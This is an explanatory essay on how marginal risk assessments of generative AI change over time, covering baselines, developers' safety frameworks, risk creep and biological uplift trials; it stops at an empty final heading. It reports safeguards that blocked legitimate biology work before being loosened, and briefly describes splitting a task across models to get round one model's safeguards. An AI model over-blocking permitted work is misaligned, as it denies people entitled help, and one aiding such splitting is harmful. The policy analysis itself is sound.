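# How marginal risk assessments of generative AI models change over time

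## What marginal risk means and how it is assessed

A marginal risk assessment estimates how much harm a generative AI model adds to what people could already do without it. Generative models produce text, images, audio or computer code, and the abilities that help most users also help people who write scam emails or malicious software. But scammers and forgers had Photoshop, mailing lists and search engines long before these models existed. Showing that a model can help with something harmful is therefore little evidence of marginal risk until someone also works out what the same person could have done without the model.

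Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given model available and the risk in a stated comparison world without it. This comparison world, called the baseline, might have no AI at all or might already contain last year's models. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. "Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in economics, so a marginal risk can be very large. It can also be negative, if a model helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model "would increase or decrease a given risk".

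Assessors work on one misuse vector at a time. A misuse vector is a specific way of doing harm with a model, such as a phishing scam or an influence operation (a covert, organised attempt to change what a population believes or does). Broader categories are too coarse because a model might be good at one task in a category and poor at another. "Cybersecurity risk", for example, covers both finding weaknesses in software and writing malware.

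Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task. A large uplift may not mean a large marginal risk, because safeguards or societal defences may stop the attack. Safeguards are measures the developer takes to limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who has access. Societal defences are protections outside the model, such as software patches, moderation by online platforms, policing and law. For example, a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

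The concept of marginal risk took hold in AI through a debate about open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how they behave) anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. Judging whether this makes such models more dangerous than the alternatives requires estimating the difference in risk, but people mostly cited evidence about the total risk from open-weight models.

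### Why the difference is easier to estimate than the total

Safety engineers in older industries assess total risk, which they define by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how they separate inherent risk, the level before any precautions, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

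Nobody can yet write a credible rule like that for an AI-assisted pandemic. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. A comparison can still be informative when the probabilities are uncertain.

Many of the unknowns are the same with and without the model. Suppose nobody knows how many people want to commit a certain fraud, or how much the average victim would lose. Researchers can still run an uplift study, in which they give a model to half of a group of volunteers, leave the other half with a search engine, and see which half does better at the task. If the model doesn't change the number of fraudsters or the size of the losses, the study shows whether the model helps, and by what proportion, without those numbers.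 The researchers would still need them to estimate how many extra victims there will be, and the model may change them.

### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure that later writers on marginal risk commonly cite. The paper adapts it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working through who might attack a system and how. It was written for open-weight models, but the steps make equal sense for any model.

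The assessor begins by identifying the threat, which means specifying the misuse vector, how someone would carry it out, who would do so, and what resources they have. A lone hacker will use the same model differently from a state intelligence service and, unlike the service, is likely to lack the skills that the model supplies.

The next step is to assess the existing risk, which is how much of this harm already happens without the model. People were running phishing scams and influence operations before any of these models existed. Researchers can sometimes measure the existing risk. In 2023, Thiel and colleagues examined online forums where offenders share child sexual abuse material and found that less than 1% of it was photorealistic and computer-generated. Later researchers can measure growth against that figure.

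The third step covers existing defences, again without the model. For phishing, these include email providers' filters and the warnings that operating systems give before a user opens a suspicious program. For abuse imagery, they include criminal law and the databases that platforms use to recognise known files. Besides listing the defences, the assessor also has to form some view of how well each one works, which several of the studies discussed below did not do adequately.

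The assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk only after establishing the existing harm and the existing defences. The assessor can then judge whether the model merely duplicates what is already available, such as biology that is also on Wikipedia, or produces something new that current defences will not handle. Kapoor and colleagues allow an open model to be compared with older technology or with a closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's own service. They warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since its safeguards also fail.

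The fifth step, ease of defence, is to assess how well defences could adapt to a risk. One that is new today may be easy to counter once people notice it, and the model itself may help. For example, language models can extend fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs to expose bugs before an attacker finds them. Defences against other harms are likely to improve only slowly and partially, or not at all.

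Last, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions about how fast models will improve, how quickly the cost of running them will fall, and how readily attackers will adopt them. This lets readers see where they disagree. Kapoor and colleagues stated theirs for two trial assessments, which found low marginal risk for automated discovery of software weaknesses and considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images. They based the first finding on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

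### What the survey of seven studies found

Kapoor and colleagues then used the steps to assess seven earlier studies, one for each misuse vector commonly raised against open models, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. The table gives their scores, where "partly" means that a study touched on the step without completing it. Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to its victim.

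| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | yes | partly | no | no | partly | no |
| Cyberattacks | partly | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| Disinformation | yes | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Biological weapons | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Voice-cloning scams | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
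| Fake sexual images of adults | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
| Child sexual abuse material | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Four of the seven studies offered no evidence on the fourth step, which establishes whether a model adds risk. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing is typical. It showed that language models can write personalised scam emails, but did not examine whether those emails would get past the protections already built into email services and operating systems. Musser's study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which includes maintaining false accounts and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is probably the larger expense.

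They claim that the studies in the tally, on their own, are insufficient evidence that open models increase the risk to society. An incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, and they did not require a study to have compared open models with anything before they included it. The tally also does not show that the added risk is small, because a missing comparison could have shown either a small or a large increase. The sample is small too, with one study per misuse vector, and they chose the studies themselves.

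In 2023, Gopal and colleagues examined what a malicious user could learn from an open model about obtaining pandemic viruses, and they recommended that policymakers avoid the spread of such models' weights. They did not check how much of the same information was already on the internet. The research institute RAND and the developer OpenAI later made that comparison. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a plain-language account of the marginal risk framework, reports that neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than participants with the internet alone. Those results apply to the models of that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully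 help novices develop biological weapons.

The view that assessors should compare a model's risks with those of existing alternatives has spread faster than the practice. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness in marginal terms. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as still unclear.

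Even a complete assessment would leave much undecided. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk or account for what the world loses if the model is withheld. It also covers only known kinds of harm, so it misses any misuse that nobody has thought of. Some defences also require several parties to act together. For example, model developers and social media platforms would both have to act against fake sexual images. The framework can be used to identify that need, but it cannot make them cooperate.

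### Risk as a product of three numbers

The six steps organise an argument, and a simple formula shows how the pieces combine. For a single misuse vector over one year:

*risk = attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

Marginal risk is that product with the model minus that product without it. Writing A for attempts, P for the chance of success and H for the harm of each success, with 1 for the world that has the model and 0 for the baseline:

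*marginal risk = (A₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (A₀ × P₀ × H₀)*

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates this way. They further split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, because a model can attract new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. They first estimate the baseline from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, then ask outside experts to check it. To test this check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, in a field with unusually good records.

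In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year, and 2% of attempts succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 3%. Every success costs its victim the same amount, so the number of successes measures the harm. Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one way.

| Situation | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
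| Starting case | 200 × 2% = 4 | 200 × 3% = 6 | 2 |
| Defences halve both success rates | 200 × 1% = 2 | 200 × 1.5% = 3 | 1 |
| Another tool already gives 3% | 200 × 3% = 6 | 200 × 3% = 6 | 0 |
| The model also doubles the attempts | 200 × 2% = 4 | 400 × 3% = 12 | 8 |

Marginal risk can differ from the change in absolute risk, as the second and third rows show. When defences improve, the model still adds one fraud a year, but the total falls to 3, from 4 before the model appeared. When another tool already does the same job, the model adds no frauds, but the total rises from 4 to 6 a year. An assessor who looked only at marginal risk would miss this increase.

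In the last row, the effects multiply. The better success rate alone would add 2 frauds and the extra attempts alone would add 4, but together they add 8 because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. An uplift study would have detected only the change from 2% to 3%. The same arithmetic applies to a model that is no better than an existing tool but is cheaper or easier to get. If the existing tool already gives a 3% success rate and the new model doubles the attempts, it adds 6 frauds without making any criminal more skilled.

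Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase in risk, with no single factor driving it. When nine experts estimated the effect of AI on one of these attacks, they disagreed far more about the quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probabilities. So the probabilities, which researchers can test on volunteers, are also the estimates on which experts already agree most. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions, which seems right given how much they depend on expert judgement.

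The chance of success usually depends on several steps. A fraudster, for example, has to write a convincing message, get it past a filter, persuade the victim to pay and then collect the money. If the chance of writing a good enough message is 50% and the chance of completing the remaining steps is 4%, the overall chance is 2%. A model that raises the first figure to 75% brings the overall chance to 3%. The 25-point gain would be striking in a laboratory test of writing, but it raises the chance of a successful fraud by only one percentage point. If the attacker cannot complete one of the later steps, better writing does not raise the overall chance.

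Percentages can mislead in the other direction too. If the success rate of attempted fraud rises from 2% to 3%, that is a 50% increase, but it means 2 extra frauds in 200 attempts and 2,000 in 200,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in actual amounts of harm for this reason, and notes that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

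The model has the same abilities and safeguards in the first three rows of the table, but its marginal risk is 2, 1 or 0 depending on what other people have built in the meantime. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, also treats risk as an expected amount of harm that can change with the conditions of deployment, rather than a fixed property of the model. An assessment therefore needs a date and a record of the tools and defences that existed on that date. An estimate of 2 that was correct in January could be wrong by December because a bank improved its checks, a rival released a similar tool, or word spread among criminals and the attempts doubled.

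## Choosing the baseline

An assessor has to choose which of the tools available on the date of an assessment to include in the baseline. Someone planning a biological attack in 2026 can consult textbooks, a search engine and many existing AI models. A new model may add a great deal to what the textbooks and search engine provide, but almost nothing once the existing models are included. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a developer reports a danger, even for the same model on the same day.

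### Four baselines and what they measure

The simplest baseline is people working without the model, and comparing against it shows whether the model helps people at all. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uplift studies of biological and cyber risks typically still let people in the baseline group search the internet.

Researchers also use the term "human baseline" for the score that people get on the same test as a model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these scores must be more rigorous and transparent to allow meaningful comparisons. Even a careful human baseline does not measure uplift, because a model might outscore virologists on a written exam and still be of little use to a novice in the lab.

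The baseline can also be fixed at the technology of a past date. Later models do not alter it, so it shows how much has changed since then. The choice of year matters because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so "the best models of 2023" include both, while "the tools of 2021" include neither. A past date also fixes everything besides AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2021, a strict comparison with 2021 will attribute some of the equipment's effect to the model.

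A developer can instead compare a new model with its own previous one to see what the update changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison model. This method works well for noticing that an update has made something worse, but it cannot show whether the earlier model was already dangerous.

The remaining option is the best model already available from any developer. This comparison comes closest to showing what the developer would prevent by withholding the new model. Tse and colleagues use a version of it to decide where to focus effort. An open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Comparisons with a previous model or the best available one use a rolling baseline, which moves forward as new models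 come out.

In an invented example, 31% of volunteers who use a new model complete a difficult laboratory-planning task. The table shows how much the model adds compared with each baseline.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Success with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a search engine | Does the model help at all? | 10% | 21 points |
| Best models of 2023 | How much has changed since 2023? | 15% | 16 points |
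| Developer's previous model | What does this update change? | 26% | 5 points |
| Best model already available | What would withholding this model prevent? | 30% | 1 point |

Given evidence they both accept, one assessor could truthfully report that the model triples people's success rate, and another that it improves on existing tools by one percentage point.

The baseline also affects how easy the difference is to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 21-point difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting the 1-point difference with the same probability takes about 33,000 people in each group. A trial of that size is unrealistic, so a developer that tests against the best available model will usually find no significant difference, whether the true difference is zero or one point.

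### What the companies have written

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Most contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold often determines the baseline, sometimes through a single word or a footnote.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses several baselines. OpenAI tracks a kind of risk only if, among other things, the harm is "net new", meaning that people without the most advanced AI could not cause it at the same scale or cost using existing tools. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could do with unlimited use of 2021's tools. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is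 how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024.

A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but the threshold doesn't specify a date for "existing". If criminals have already used another model to get past a bottleneck, it is debatable whether that bottleneck still exists. The threshold could therefore change even if its wording stays the same.

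OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote later to meet Californian and European law, keeps 2021 as the baseline for help to novices. But it defines the tier below partly by "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, again without giving a date. A model that offered little beyond what is public today but a lot beyond the tools of 2021 would fit both tiers.

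Anthropic's fixed baseline has become less prominent. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described Anthropic as using a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before counting safeguards. Anthropic is a member of the Forum, an industry body. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version effective from July, the date is in a footnote to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, has no such footnote.

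Meta changed the most. In 2025, it based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, and the Forum reported that Meta counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. Under this rule, if three companies' models can each enable the same attack, none does so uniquely, and each company could conclude that its own model falls below the threshold.

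In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Its main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, and several models can meet that test at once. "Net new" now means that people could not cause the harm without general-purpose AI, and the cyberattack scenarios compare cost and time with a world "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Meta has kept "uniquely enable" in one part of its highest tier, which covers models whose risk it cannot mitigate in the planned release.

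The new baseline is today's world without advanced AI, rather than the world at a past date, so it still includes cheaper laboratory equipment. It is hard to decide what else to remove, because AI has helped people design some of that equipment and write much of the software.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps its 2025 wording. The company considers how much a model adds to current tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models", so the baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better open model. This comparison is one consideration in a broader assessment, and a small difference would not by itself clear a model.

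| Company | Baseline in 2025 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons | 2021 kept for help to novices; undated comparison with public information in the tier below |
| Anthropic | 2023, for first assessments of risk | 2023, in a footnote on novel weapons |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Mainly a world without advanced AI |
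| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | Unchanged |

Amazon's 2025 framework refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" but doesn't specify whether a competitor's model counts as a tool. It is also unclear, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024, whether a baseline that includes current AI covers the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If a company's own models count, each model it releases makes its next one look less risky.

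### How small additions accumulate

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. They call a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems and "post-AI" if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Their concern is that a shift towards post-AI baselines could let the total risk become unacceptable while every model appears safe. Step by step, the argument runs:

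1. Developers compare each new model with the most dangerous models already available.
2. They release the model if it adds less risk than they are willing to tolerate.
3. Once released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next model.
4. The amounts added are small but above zero, and they do not go away.
5. No one compares the total with a limit.
6. The total can therefore pass any limit, although every release met the developers' test.

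The Frontier Model Forum gives the same warning and calls the effect "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. The warning is somewhat more credible because several of the Forum's members use the kind of comparison it warns about.

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1.0%, and six models come out one after another, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Developers will tolerate an increase of up to 0.5 points, measured from the previous release under the rolling test and from the original 1.0% under the fixed test.

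| Release | Yearly risk | Added since previous release | Rolling test | Added since the start | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.3 | pass | 0.3 | pass |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.3 | pass | 0.6 | fail |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.3 | pass | 0.9 | fail |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0.3 | pass | 1.2 | fail |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.3 | pass | 1.5 | fail |
| 6 | 2.8% | 0.3 | pass | 1.8 | fail |

All six models pass the rolling test, even though the yearly risk nearly triples, from 1.0% to 2.8%. A single model that raised the risk by that much would have failed. A developer could therefore pass by spreading the same increase over more frequent releases. Setting the tolerance per year instead of per release would remove that advantage, but the total could still grow without limit over several years.

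If each release adds a proportion of the existing risk, the growth is even faster. Six increases of 30% would take the yearly risk from 1.0% to 4.8%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release by comparison with the previous one. But it also suggests comparing a new model with other available models to find out what its release would add. The two recommendations are consistent if the comparison is only part of the basis for the decision.

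The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A model that merely duplicates an existing one may add no risk, and defences may remove the risk that earlier models added. If better policing and filtering reduced the risk by 0.3 percentage points between releases, the yearly risk would keep returning to 1.0% without accumulating. Chen and Alaga claim only that risk can accumulate. A rolling test cannot show whether this is happening for a given misuse vector, because it does not measure total risk.

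A rolling baseline also does not have to produce risk creep. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the tolerance is zero, the permitted risk can only stay the same or fall. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas people can often go on using old models after a new one is released. Total risk can then still rise if the new model attracts more attackers.

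The fixed test also depends on a stated limit. A developer that fixes its baseline at 2021 but never states how much added risk is too much cannot fail this test either. Companies seldom state a limit that outsiders could use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that others can verify.

### The case against fixed baselines

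Fixed baselines become more hypothetical every year. Murray and colleagues estimate their baselines from past records, and in their model of cyberattacks, the baseline is a world where attackers make no significant use of AI. As more attackers adopt AI, new incidents stop being evidence about that world. The estimate then depends on increasingly old records, and assessors have to guess how cybercrime would have developed without AI.

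Trials with human participants have a similar problem, because volunteers who have used chatbots for years may have learned biology from them and keep that knowledge when researchers take the chatbot away. The comparison group then performs better than it would have in 2021, and the measured uplift is too small. Volunteers who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find, and they may differ from likely attackers in age, education or interest in technology. Even a group restricted to a search engine now sees AI-written answers above the results unless the researchers block them.

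Some risks have no baseline without AI, such as scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, as Murray and colleagues note. The risk without AI is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

The Forum's objections are more practical. A static standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. Both objections have some merit, though a competitive disadvantage does not affect whether the measurement is correct. Comparing against today's world without AI, as Meta's new framework does, largely addresses the second objection.

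A fixed test also stops distinguishing between models once the total has passed the limit, so it can't help a developer choose between them. In the six-release example, a seventh model would fail as the sixth did, whether it added no risk or lowered the risk slightly by drawing users away from a more dangerous rival.

A fixed baseline overstates what withholding one model would achieve. In the laboratory-planning example, people succeed 10% of the time with a search engine and 31% with the new model, a difference of 21 points. If the developer withheld the new model, people could still succeed 30% of the time with the best existing model, so withholding it would lower success by only 1 point.

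That reasoning has its own weakness, as an invented example in the online discussion *Marginal risk is BS* shows. Three developers are racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so if the three are interchangeable, each can say it adds only 2.88 percentage points. Those contributions sum to 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points that no developer counts as its own.

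One participant objected that this calculation ignores that developers could coordinate. The objection also applies to the laboratory-planning example. If one developer acts alone, the relevant figure is 1 point. If every developer withheld its advanced models, and nobody could still use the old ones, it would be 21. The fixed baseline is therefore a poor estimate of what one company can prevent, but a much better estimate of what all of them could prevent together.

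### Whether reporting both is enough

Developers could report results against both kinds of baseline, since the two measure different things. For the sixth release in the example, a developer would state that the model adds 0.3 points to the current risk and that the total has risen by 1.8 points since the start. Readers could then see the accumulated increase without attributing it to a single model. Meta's new framework partly takes this approach. It sets its main thresholds without counting other advanced AI as an existing tool, and Meta also commits to publishing test results for a "reference class" of comparable models.

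An assessor could report both without recreating the conditions of 2021 for every release. They could record what each model adds to the previous one and sum the increases, much as statisticians link yearly price changes into a long-run index. The errors would also accumulate: if each of the six figures is uncertain by 0.2 points either way, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about 0.5 points. If each increase is too small to detect and assessors record it as zero, the sum will be zero however much the risk has risen. Assessors would therefore need to keep the estimates and their margins of error, and occasionally repeat the comparison with a fixed baseline.

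Reporting both figures does not settle whether to release a model. The second release passes the rolling test and fails the fixed one, so a developer that has not said in advance which test it will apply can choose the one that permits the release. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be more open about the factors behind a risk. They also recommend preparing to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which requires action beyond better reporting.

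It is also unclear who should act. If six different companies made the six models, none of them added more than 0.3 points, and none could bring the total back to 1.0% by withdrawing its own model. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that the overall risk depends on many developers. This division fits the two baselines fairly well, because a company can take responsibility for what its own model adds, but managing the total requires a regulator or an agreement between companies. Until one of those exists, no one is obliged to respond to the total, even if a developer publishes an accurate figure for it.

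## How growing capability changes the assessment

The six releases in the invented example each added the same 0.3 points to the yearly risk. Real models are unlikely to add risk so evenly. Models can improve for years with little effect on a particular harm and then begin to have a large effect, and a model can become more dangerous after its release even if its developer changes nothing. Biological weapons are a good test case because researchers have run a series of trials on how much models help people with the work. Most of the trials that compared plans or laboratory work found no clear uplift, but developers still strengthened their protections.

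### The last obstacle in a chain

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and the whole attempt fails if any one of them does. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which draws on consultations with biosecurity experts, describes the processes as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure" and notes that they often have one or more bottleneck steps.

Suppose a harmful project has three steps. A novice with a search engine has a 50% chance of completing each of the first two, but only a 1% chance of completing the third. Three models then come out in turn, and each makes one step easier.

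| Available to the novice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.25% |
| First model | 90% | 50% | 1% | 0.45% |
| Second model | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.81% |
| Third model | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% |

The first two models each add less than half a percentage point, and the third adds almost 40. An assessor who extrapolated from the first two would have expected another tiny increase. A trial of the second model would also have given little warning, because with 100 volunteers using it and 100 using a search engine, the researchers could expect about one success in total.

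How much each model adds also depends on the order in which the models come. If the third model had come first, it would have raised the chance to 12.5%. The two earlier models looked almost harmless, but they more than tripled what people could do with the third. Assessors can detect some of this effect by recording how far people get as well as whether they finish, and by finding out which step stops most of them.

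### Prices, tools and combinations

A fall in price mainly increases the number of attempts, because more people can afford to try. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

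The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An ability that only a well-funded group can afford may therefore become affordable to most people quite soon. The exact rate is uncertain and depends on the test. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 academic study, cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

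Cheap models are also harder to supervise if people can run them at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the most advanced models.

For biological weapons, the price of the model was probably never the main obstacle. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), volunteers sent the models about 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or roughly 900 in all. At 30 cents each, those prompts would have cost $270, a tiny fraction of the cost of equipping a laboratory. Lower prices matter more for cyberattacks and mass persuasion, which involve far more attempts.

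A model can also become more useful after release because people connect it to better tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in several steps. The agents did three kinds of biology work, including designing pieces of DNA and writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. When the researchers ran one model's code on a real robot, the robot assembled the DNA correctly. Such a robot does some of the work that would otherwise require manual skill, although someone still has to obtain it and set it up.

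Further training has a similar effect. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems, released since their trial, that make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences. Sometimes a better prompt or tool is enough. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met only about 41% of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. Anyone who finds a prompt or tool that has the same effect as those hints will improve the model's performance without changing the model itself. A test at release can only measure performance with the prompts and tools available at the time.

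People can also use several models at once, which is why Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices a choice of models. A malicious user could check one model's answers against another's, or give the innocent-looking parts of a task to the most capable model and the rest to a weaker one without safeguards. If one model can complete only the first half of a task and another only the second half, neither adds anything alone, but a user with both can complete the task. Testing each model separately would miss this. The study had no group restricted to a single model, so it does not show how much combining models adds in practice.

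### Early trials of written plans

The two trials of early 2024 that found no significant advantage over the internet both tested planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams at RAND play attackers and write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Each member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a model averaged 0.22 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

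RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. A comparison of 15 teams can detect only a large difference, so a smaller one may have gone unnoticed. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and DailyAI reported Mouton's warning that later ones might close the gap in knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Graders then marked their answers on the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. If the difference between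 the groups is real, GPT-4 helped the biologists more, perhaps because they knew what to ask.

### Stronger protections without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The company reserved these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do so.

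Anthropic explained in its announcement that a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached the capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

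In a small trial, Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift among Opus 4 users planning how to acquire a biological weapon, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so figures like this one are imprecise. But even an imprecise figure that suggests uplift makes it hard to say that a model is safely below a threshold.

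The decision therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. If the rule had been to add protections only after someone demonstrated significant uplift, the same evidence would have justified releasing Opus 4 under the old protections. Anthropic's rule makes sense if adding unnecessary protections does much less harm than omitting necessary ones. The company could also remove the protections later if it found the model was below the threshold.

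Anthropic aimed the protections at marginal risk. It wanted to block extended help with a whole weapons process, beyond what is possible without language models, not single facts that anyone can look up. The protections still blocked legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company later cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Precaution evidently hinders biologists, and will keep doing so if a company never revisits its safeguards.

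OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" threshold for biology. In a post that Futurism quotes, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and treated it as having reached that threshold. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

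### Novices in the laboratory

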